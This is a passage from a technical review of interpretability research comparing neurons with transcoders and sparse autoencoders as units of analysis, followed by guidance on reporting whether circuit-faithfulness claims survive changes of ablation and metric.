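Two concepts can have dissimilar activations even when the neurons aren't monosemantic. Suppose the concepts produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two neurons, so each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is still zero, but the second neuron now responds equally to both concepts.

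The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Discouraging rare, strong activations could help BERT, and discouraging similar activations could help Llama, but neither result shows whether monosemantic neurons are useful.

The first group replied in *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025). Neurons that a separate method had matched to a concept scored higher on that concept. Scores fell with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Discouraging high scores during pretraining improved accuracy on prompts without worked examples by an average of 2.0% over ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random, improved it by an average of 0.7%, but both methods gained 1.7% in the 410-million-parameter model. The group acknowledges that its analysis depends heavily on the choice of concepts and that there is no agreed way to choose them.

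### Neuron selectivity as models grow

An average over all neurons can hide opposite trends. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta neurons", which have similar activations in independently trained models. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

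In Pythia, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's output weights concentrate on a few vocabulary tokens. This selectivity rose with model size for Rosetta neurons but stayed near zero for the rest. In vision models, an AI judge rated each neuron based on the 20 images that activated it most. As model size increased, the judge rated more of the Rosetta neurons as monosemantic and fewer of the others.

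Suppose a small model has 1,000 neurons, of which 100 are Rosetta neurons with a selectivity of 4 and the rest have a selectivity of 0.5. Its average selectivity is 0.85. A larger model has 10,000 neurons, of which 400 are Rosetta neurons with a selectivity of 6 and the rest have a selectivity of 0.3. Its average is lower, at 0.53, even though its Rosetta neurons are more selective. A pattern like this could explain why larger Pythia models look less monosemantic overall, but the studies measured different things.

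A neuron that responds to only a few tokens may still not represent a single concept, since the tokens could be unrelated. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies, but they also tested one Rosetta neuron for JavaScript on labelled code. Using its activation to pick JavaScript functions from a multilingual collection gave an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for another neuron that was active on JavaScript but had no match in the other model.

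## Neurons or learned features as the unit of analysis

The JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues tested suggests that some neurons are selective enough to interpret directly. Most recent work on circuits nevertheless replaces neurons with learned features. For MLPs, the usual tool is a transcoder, a sparse learned replacement for the whole layer. A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts its output $y$. Leaving out constant terms,

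$$y \approx \hat{y} = \sum_f a_f(x)\, d_f$$

Here $a_f(x)$ is the activation of feature $f$, and $d_f$ is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. On any one token, most features have zero activation. An MLP computes a sum of the same form over its neurons, so researchers can score neurons and features on the same measures.

### The case for learned features

The standard objection to neurons is that they are polysemantic. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) add in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature typically combines an extremely large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit traced through all of them can become intractably large.

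In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with learned features in an 18-layer model. They trained ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP. For the neurons, they set all activations below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated interpretability scores. When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

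This baseline keeps strongly active neurons, whether or not they affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that stronger activations were easier to interpret, and wrote that neurons could still produce useful insights with the rest of their method.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their means. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself removed the model's preference.

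One of the two changes that made neurons competitive with autoencoder latents was a different definition of a neuron. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates individually meaningful. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

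The second change was in how units were ranked. With integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between the singular and plural versions of a prompt, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those made of latents. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient through a version of the model with its nonlinearities frozen. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect results on both tests. RelP did not inflate the scores, because it only selected the units and the tests used the original model. Part of the earlier gap evidently came from failing to find the right neurons.

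Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues traced how a chat version of Llama gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, they found 257 neurons and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons on an autoencoder benchmark

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, scored neurons on SAEBench as if they were latents. The table gives some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The fourth column gives the results when only the ten strongest neurons on each token are kept.

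| | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| SCR, 20 removed | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and learned features are similarly interpretable, because the differences between them are usually much smaller than the variation between seeds and settings. But that much variation would also hide a real difference. The full set of neurons scores closer to the random network than to the autoencoder on autointerpretability. The neurons' perfect absorption score is also weak evidence, because units that don't represent the first letters of words have nothing to absorb, and the random network scores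 almost as well.

Keeping only ten neurons raises the autointerpretability score almost to the autoencoder's level, but lowers the sparse probing score below the random network's. The weaker activations are apparently harder to describe but still carry information that a classifier can use.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing their source. The rater judged that eight neurons and 11 transcoder features represented a concept, such as a topic, and Ye and colleagues emphasise how close these counts are. Including units that respond to a surface pattern, such as a particular word, raises the number of interpretable units to 14 neurons and 27 transcoder features.

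### Reconstructing the layer or preserving the prediction

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders on several measures and found that the winner depended on the measure. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input and can be strongly positive or negative. They therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and kept a fixed number of the strongest units per token, usually 32 to 128. In Qwen 3, the activation a unit needs to be kept grows about tenfold from early to late layers. A single threshold for the whole model, which Ameisen and colleagues appear to have used, would treat those layers very differently.

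At first, the pruned neurons did badly in Gemma 3 4B. Their KL divergence was high, and their FVU was above 1, worse than a constant guess. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to the pruned output $y_k$:

$$\hat{y} = W y_k + b$$

The neurons had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but substantially higher FVU. Neurons also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in other models.

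The two measures capture different things, since FVU counts errors that later layers ignore. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly on KL divergence and describe no such stage for the transcoders. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* found that a short fine-tune on KL divergence helps autoencoders, so it might help transcoders too. The result shows that neurons can support good predictions, but showing that they do so better than transcoders would require giving both the same fine-tuning.

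The correction is also large, with about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, but it leaves the neurons as separate units. Because it is linear, a researcher could merge $W$ with the MLP's output weights, which would change the direction each neuron adds to the residual stream but not the rule that activates it. Some of the correction's benefit may come simply from repairing Gemma 3's normalisation of the MLP's output, which pruning probably disrupts.

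The transcoders' lead on FVU also depends on the correction. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a linear path directly from the layer's input to its output, the neurons' FVU dropped below the transcoders' in their comparison across models, but KL divergence did not improve. That path bypasses the neurons, so the lower FVU is not evidence that the neurons explain more of the layer.

Another of their measures, Jacobian similarity, needs no correction. An MLP's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of the pruned neurons was at least as similar to the full MLP's as the transcoder's was. This supports using neurons without extra training as the unit of analysis, though they have a built-in advantage because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons.

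### Strongest examples or the whole range

To measure monosemanticity, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. They chose the excerpts in two ways. In the first, they took the ten that activated the unit most. In the second, they sorted all the stored excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

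Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the excerpts that activated them most strongly, but their scores fell noticeably further on excerpts from the whole activation range. These results can both be correct, because the strongest excerpts show what a unit responds to most, while the whole range shows what its activity usually means. Labeling a neuron from its strongest excerpts is misleading when the neuron is only moderately active in a circuit. Keeping the 64 strongest units per token doesn't remove this problem, since a unit can be among those 64 without being near its own maximum.

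One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is active on "red", but also on "transparent", "display" and "appear". When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active along with one for colours in general and one for similar-sounding words such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders has features for which the examples that activate them most strongly contain only "red". The output direction of one such feature is close to a weighted sum of four neurons (cosine similarity 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone). Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate concepts that neurons mix.

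Neurons can also be combined without a transcoder. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations into groups of neurons. These groups matched autoencoders on interpretability benchmarks and were better for steering the model's output.

### Probing for concepts and for two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. With one unit per probe, neurons had the higher average AUC in all nine model-transcoder pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, the averages were 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks and the transcoder on 18, with 25 ties. With 16 units per probe, the averages were closer, at 0.919 for neurons and 0.907 for the transcoder.

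They chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates both averages. In another of the study's tables, the lead for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.011 instead of about 0.04. Ye and colleagues found the opposite order in Gemma-2-2B, but they used different tasks, a different transcoder and a single layer. Sparse probing therefore gives no general ranking of neurons and transcoders.

The transcoders' few wins were consistently on tasks about two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, half of the examples contained it and half contained only one of its words in the relevant position. They report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons. In their detailed results, this figure is consistent with probes that use eight neurons, which scored between 0.982 and 0.991 depending on the layer. Single neurons scored between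 0.854 and 0.891, and single transcoder features between 0.964 and 0.988.

For 75.6% of the phrases, the web text that most strongly activated the best single transcoder unit for the phrase contained that phrase. This was true for none of the phrases when the units were neurons.

AUC can be high when this match rate is zero because the probing data contain only the phrase and near misses. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security", 1 on the near misses and 10 on an unrelated word. It separates the test examples perfectly, but in ordinary text it activates most strongly on the unrelated word. This is more likely because the phrases are rare. The rarest phrases Shabalin and Piotrowski considered occur about three times per million tokens, so a unit that is active on 0.1% of other tokens has about 1,000 other activations for every three on the phrase.

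AUC is therefore misleading as evidence that a neuron represents the phrase, although it shows that a classifier can extract the information. The match rate is better evidence of a dedicated unit, but it uses only one example per unit and cannot detect a phrase that several neurons represent together.

The 75.6% also comes from a single transcoder, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope series. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7% of the phrases while an ordinary one matched 2.6%, even though their AUCs were similar. Neurons in the expert networks of Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1%. A model with many more neurons may have room for more specific ones.

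### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Neurons and learned features overlap partly because transcoders learn copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, typically with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its activations.

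Ye and colleagues emphasised the features that match no neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, only 3.2% of transcoder features had an output direction with a similarity above 0.9 to some neuron's, and 66% had no similarity above 0.3 to any neuron's. They used a stricter threshold for a match, but they also counted every feature equally, however often it was active. Features that match a neuron are active more than ten times as often as the others, so a small share of the features can account for most of the activity.

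Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are also the most reliable part of a transcoder. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and counted the features that appeared in both. In transcoders with about 260,000 features and a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, 62% of the recurring features were neuron features. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained these other recurring features. The Gemma Scope transcoder that did best on phrases uses JumpReLU.

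Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic experiment also leaves a larger role for features that don't closely match neurons than they suggest. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, disabling 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. Removing only the 63 related transcoder features that closely match neurons left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 related features had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%, about 45 points lower than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may therefore compensate when the neuron features are missing, much as backup heads do on the indirect object task, although Shabalin and Piotrowski take them to be artefacts of training.

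Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are a stronger basis for interpretability than researchers commonly assume. They think new dictionaries should have to beat a baseline of about 64 neurons per token, with positive and negative signs counted separately. They concede that transcoders may be better for very specific concepts and for early layers, where neuron features made up at most a third of the units in the circuits they traced. They are also unsure how far the original model represents the phrases and colours that transcoders isolate.

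## How to report whether a finding survives a change of measure

The comparison of neurons with transcoders had different winners on different measures, and readers can see this only because Shabalin and Piotrowski reported several. Most studies report fewer, which makes conflicting results hard to reconcile. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. A researcher can avoid much of this confusion with the following procedure:

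1. State the claim so that a possible result would contradict it.
2. List the analytic choices, and separate those that change the question from those that are arbitrary.
3. Vary the arbitrary choices.
4. Measure how much the results vary from run to run when nothing else changes.
5. Put a random or untrained baseline through the same analysis.
6. Report the effects on the score, the ranking and the claim separately, with the spread over prompts.
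7. Name the conditions under which the claim reverses.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two 200-edge circuits for the indirect object task, A or B, is more faithful to GPT-2 small. The researcher tests both under resample, mean and zero ablation and scores each test by logit difference, KL divergence and probability difference, which gives nine comparisons.

### A claim that a result could contradict

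The claim "A captures the mechanism better" can't be tested, because the researcher can always blame an unwelcome score on the metric. A testable version is "A's output is closer than B's to the full model's under all three ablations", which a single reversed comparison would disprove.

The second version also avoids the word "mechanism", because the scores don't measure mechanisms. *Position* (2026) argues that common validation measures don't test the assumptions behind causal claims. For example, if ablating a component has no effect, the structure a researcher was looking for may be absent, or it may be spread over many components. The paper proposes that anyone who makes a causal claim should disclose such assumptions, but concedes that researchers could avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal words.

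It helps to write the claim down before running the experiment. Mahale kept a dated list of every departure from the registered plan, noting whether each decision came before or after the result it affected. A small study can do this with a text file.

### Choices that change the question

In psychology, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, divide analytic choices by what researchers know about the options. The options may be equivalent, which makes the choice arbitrary, or one may be better, or they may measure different effects. Often nobody knows which of these is true, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating any analysis of such choices as exploratory.

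Interpretability research involves both arbitrary choices and choices that change the question. Van der Ben and colleagues consider it arbitrary which example texts an explainer sees, which model writes the description and how the description is worded. They are more cautious about treating the choice of corpus as arbitrary, because a latent may behave differently on source code. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts and found different circuits in GPT-2 small, with overlap between circuits varying most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. They describe increasing the noise as changing the question from "which components respond to small disturbances?" to "which components respond to large ones?"

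For circuits A and B, the choice of test prompts is arbitrary, but the choice of metric isn't, because logit difference measures the preference between two names and KL divergence takes every word into account. The ablation is harder to classify because zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can make the model produce a name at all. Resample and mean ablation don't test this if the replacement activations come from three-name sentences. All nine comparisons are worth running, but they don't all test the same thing.

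In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman doubt that such classifications will settle much in practice. They expect uncertain cases to be common and worry that researchers will call two options equivalent only when both support their result. This is a good reason to record the classification, and a sentence justifying each choice, before seeing any scores.

### Grids padded with weak options

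Testing more combinations isn't always better. Suppose a researcher treats five yes-or-no choices as arbitrary when each has one better option. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, contains all five better options. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. The median result across all the combinations therefore mostly reflects analyses with at least one worse option.

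According to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a political science analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas covered 3.6 billion combinations of choices, and the sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that most of them were inferior and made the uncertainty look larger than it was. Auspurg prefers a few carefully chosen models (Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that experts disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set can assume away the uncertainty under study. They added that more than 65% of the coefficients were statistically insignificant even in Auspurg's smaller set.

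An insignificant coefficient can still have the expected sign, so that last figure doesn't show that the finding reverses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which reanalysed published studies in 1,755 ways, reports sign and significance separately. For one study, all 216 specifications gave the published direction, but only 30% were also statistically significant. The paper also identifies the choice that mattered most for each study. For this one, that choice changed the share of specifications supporting the published conclusion by 56 percentage points. Interpretability researchers could similarly report both how often A leads B and how often it leads by more than the noise.

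Mahale's protocol requires a citation for every option. This keeps out invented options, but a citation shows only that someone has used a method, not that it suits the claim. Ganslmeier and Vlandas are right that there is no neutral way to choose the grid. But researchers can show the result for each option, so that a reader who rejects zero ablation can ignore the rows that use it.

### The cost on large models

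The amount of computation required depends on whether researchers search for new circuits or score existing ones. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt, according to the formula that Méloux and colleagues give. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs, and a large model has far more edges.

Scoring A and B takes much less compute. Testing two circuits with three ablations on 500 prompts requires 3,000 runs, not counting those that supply the replacement activations, and repeating everything five times requires 15,000. Using three metrics instead of one adds little compute, because all three are calculated from the same output.

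When the grid is too large to run in full, Short et al. allow for running only a sample of the plausible analyses. If 100 analyses are chosen at random, the estimated share that support a claim has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however large the grid is. Changing one choice at a time from a default also takes few runs, but it misses the effects of combining choices. In Mahale's study, circuit size depended mostly on particular pairings of ablation and corruption, which that approach would not have revealed.

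### Noise and a baseline

To measure run-to-run noise, the researcher repeats the comparison with new samples of prompts and replacement activations. If both circuits face the same prompts in each run, much of the noise cancels when their scores are subtracted. With $s$ for the standard deviation of that difference over five runs, the average difference is reliable at the 5% level if it exceeds

$$\frac{2.78\,s}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.24\,s$$

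If $s$ is 0.08 for logit difference, the smallest reliable difference is 0.10. This is lower than the threshold Chanin calculated for autoencoders, which applies to single, independent runs.

Lan and colleagues recommend running every method on a null baseline, such as a random model or scrambled labels, and checking that the result gets worse. For A and B, the natural baseline is a set of random circuits with 200 edges. The random circuits have to be the same size as A and B, because the result of Mahale's comparison with random circuits reversed once size was held fixed.

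A baseline also protects against scores that rise without any improvement in the explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this with explanations that highlight the important words in a text. Let $f$ be the model's confidence in its predicted label, $x$ the whole text and $e$ the highlighted words. Two common scores are

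$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

where $x \setminus e$ is the text without the highlighted words. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive and 40% confident once the highlighted words are gone, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether a text was whole, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed, and then wrapped the model in a program that used the detector. For whole texts, the program returned the model's ordinary prediction. When the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence in the original label to 0, which raises comprehensiveness in the example from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7. When only the highlighted words were present, it set that confidence to 1. The predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed the same.

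| Method of highlighting | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights scored higher in the wrapped model than any real method did in the original model. A researcher who saw only attention's score of 0.89 in the wrapped model might be impressed, but running random highlights through the same model would show that they scored 0.65 without explaining anything.

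Checking a second score would not have exposed the problem, because on another data set the wrapper raised both scores, comprehensiveness by an average of 0.63 and sufficiency by 0.20. Hsia and colleagues also inflated a different set of metrics, EVAL-X, whose designers meant them to catch explanations that merely encode the answer.

Hsia and colleagues show that altering a model can change its behaviour on damaged inputs while its ordinary behaviour stays the same. Circuit scores have the same weakness, because ablation also puts a network in states it doesn't normally reach. The results don't show that published scores are inflated, because Hsia and colleagues had to alter the model to get them. The risk is probably greatest when someone trains a model to do well on an interpretability score.

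### Why "A wins 67% of the time" is a poor report

Suppose A leads in all six comparisons under resample and mean ablation, and B leads in all three under zero ablation. The flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen comparisons have different winners, is

$$F = 1 - \frac{6\times5 + 3\times2}{9\times8} = 1 - \frac{36}{72} = 0.5$$

With two possible winners and nine comparisons, the flip rate can't exceed 0.56, so the result is almost as unstable as it could be. But the flip rate doesn't show why the winner changes. It would also be 0.5 if B led on KL divergence under every ablation and A led on everything else, which would need a different explanation.

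Holding one choice fixed separates these cases. Pairs that share an ablation always agree, so their flip rate is 0. Six of the nine pairs that share a metric disagree, so fixing the metric raises the flip rate to 0.67. The ablation is therefore the decisive choice. In larger grids, researchers often fit a regression to find out which choices matter. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that this can identify the wrong choices if the regression fits the results poorly.

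"A wins 67% of the time" has the same defect as the flip rate, and it can lead readers to think that A has a 67% chance of being the better circuit. Rohrer and colleagues call this error the "illusion of probability". The percentage depends on which options the researcher happened to include. A would win 100% of the time if the researcher dropped zero ablation, and 50% if they added a second version of it that also favours B.

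The six wins also come from only two sets of ablated runs, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Geng and colleagues found that metrics computed on the same runs can all favour the wrong circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that KL divergence and the rate of changed answers were highly correlated in all their experiments.

*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" for regressions, which measures how far the alternative analyses depart from the main one and allows for correlation between them. A similar measure for circuits would avoid counting one result three times, but as a single number it would not show when the order reverses.

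"A is better under mean and resample ablation, and B is better under zero ablation" is a good report. It is barely longer than the percentage of ablations under which A is better, and it remains true if someone adds another ablation. Readers can use it to choose A if they plan to use mean ablation, or B if they consider zero ablation the right test.

### A specimen report

With invented figures, the full report could read as follows:

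> Circuits A and B have 200 edges each. The table gives average scores over five runs, each with 500 new prompts. Scores depended heavily on the ablation. For example, A's logit difference was 3.2 under mean ablation and 1.2 under zero ablation. On all three metrics, A was closer than B to the full model under resample and mean ablation, and B was closer under zero ablation. Every difference exceeds the smallest reliable difference. By logit difference, A was closer on 68% of prompts under resample ablation, 70% under mean ablation and 24% under zero ablation. Both circuits did better than all 20 random circuits of the same size. The preregistered claim that A would be closer under all three ablations is false. A narrower claim, that A is closer when the replacement activations come from sentences with three other names, fits the results but needs a test on new data.

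| Ablation | Circuit | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full model | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Resample | A | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| | B | 2.7 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| | Random | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Mean | A | 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| | B | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| | Random | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Zero | A | 1.2 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| | B | 1.9 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| | Random | 0.0 | 0.00 | 6.4 |
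| Smallest reliable difference | | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Unlike the averages, the percentages of prompts show that B is closer to the model on about three prompts in ten, even where A leads. The researcher should look at those prompts, since they may share a template or an order of names.

The results don't explain the reversal. B may contain components that the task needs and A lacks, or zeros may disrupt A more than B. The test on new data matters because the narrower claim was written to fit all nine comparisons after their results were known.

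### Where published guidelines disagree

Several groups have published advice on reporting, some of it for circuits and some for autoencoders.

| Source | What to vary or check | What to report | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Nanda | Metrics and corrupted prompts | A table with a column per metric and a row per experiment | None |
| van der Ben and colleagues | By default, the random draw of example texts | Corpus, sampling method, number of draws, explainer, and a measure of stability | ICC of at least 0.5, and top lists that overlap at least twice as much as chance |
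| Méloux and colleagues | Prompts (at least 100 resamples), settings of the search, and the intervention | Average overlap between circuits, and variation in their error | Average Jaccard overlap above 0.8 |
| Mahale | Every defensible choice | Share of specifications behind the most common claim, flip rate, discarded specifications, and results within groups | A share of 80 to 95% |
| Lan and colleagues | Sets of prompts and null baselines | Outcomes across prompts, including negative cases | None |

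The example table follows Heimersheim and Nanda's layout, which makes a reversal easy to spot. They want at least one metric to be continuous and roughly linear in the logits, such as logit difference, which they prefer. But in their list of each metric's properties, logit difference is the only one with a definite "yes" for false positives when a patch merely breaks the model, which is a reason to keep the columns for the other metrics.

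They also say that the choice of metric matters less when confirming a circuit than when searching for one, because all metrics should agree at the confirmation stage. Geng and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since KL divergence misranked far more of their indirect object circuits than logit difference did under mean ablation.

Nobody in the table simply recommends one metric for everyone. Van der Ben and colleagues want several metrics, and a standard procedure before anyone compares scores from different papers. Mahale argues that standardising the metric alone would achieve too little, and designed the protocol so that a regulator need not decide which choice is correct. These positions can be reconciled by considering what the results are for. A leaderboard needs a fixed metric and a fixed ablation so that its entries are comparable, but a claim about how a model works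 needs to be tested with different metrics and ablations, because a convention can hide a disagreement without resolving it.

The pass marks are harder to defend. Mahale's depends on the grid, which the person making the claim also chooses. In the example, six of the nine comparisons support "A is better", so the claim fails at the 80% level. Adding three more versions of mean ablation that favour A would raise its support to 15 out of 18, or 83%, and the claim would pass without any new kind of evidence.

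Van der Ben and colleagues' default check is much stricter than their test for top lists. None of their four scores reaches an ICC of 0.5 on either model when only the example texts change, so all four fail the default check. With 250 latents, two top tens pass the top-list test if they share a single latent, because that is 2.6 times the overlap expected by chance. The researchers warn that passing both tests is a minimum condition and does not guarantee that the scores are valid.

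Lan and colleagues advise against treating any guidelines as a checklist of correctness, because a study that passes may look more rigorous than it is. They prefer minimal requirements that the community can revise as evidence accumulates. Méloux and colleagues call their own overlap threshold of 0.8 tentative, which is reasonable because how much a circuit can change and still pass depends on its size. Two circuits of 200 edges must share about 178 to pass, while a circuit with fewer than nine edges fails if a single edge is replaced. On resampled prompts, the indirect object circuits failed in all three models, but GPT-2 small's one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement passed.
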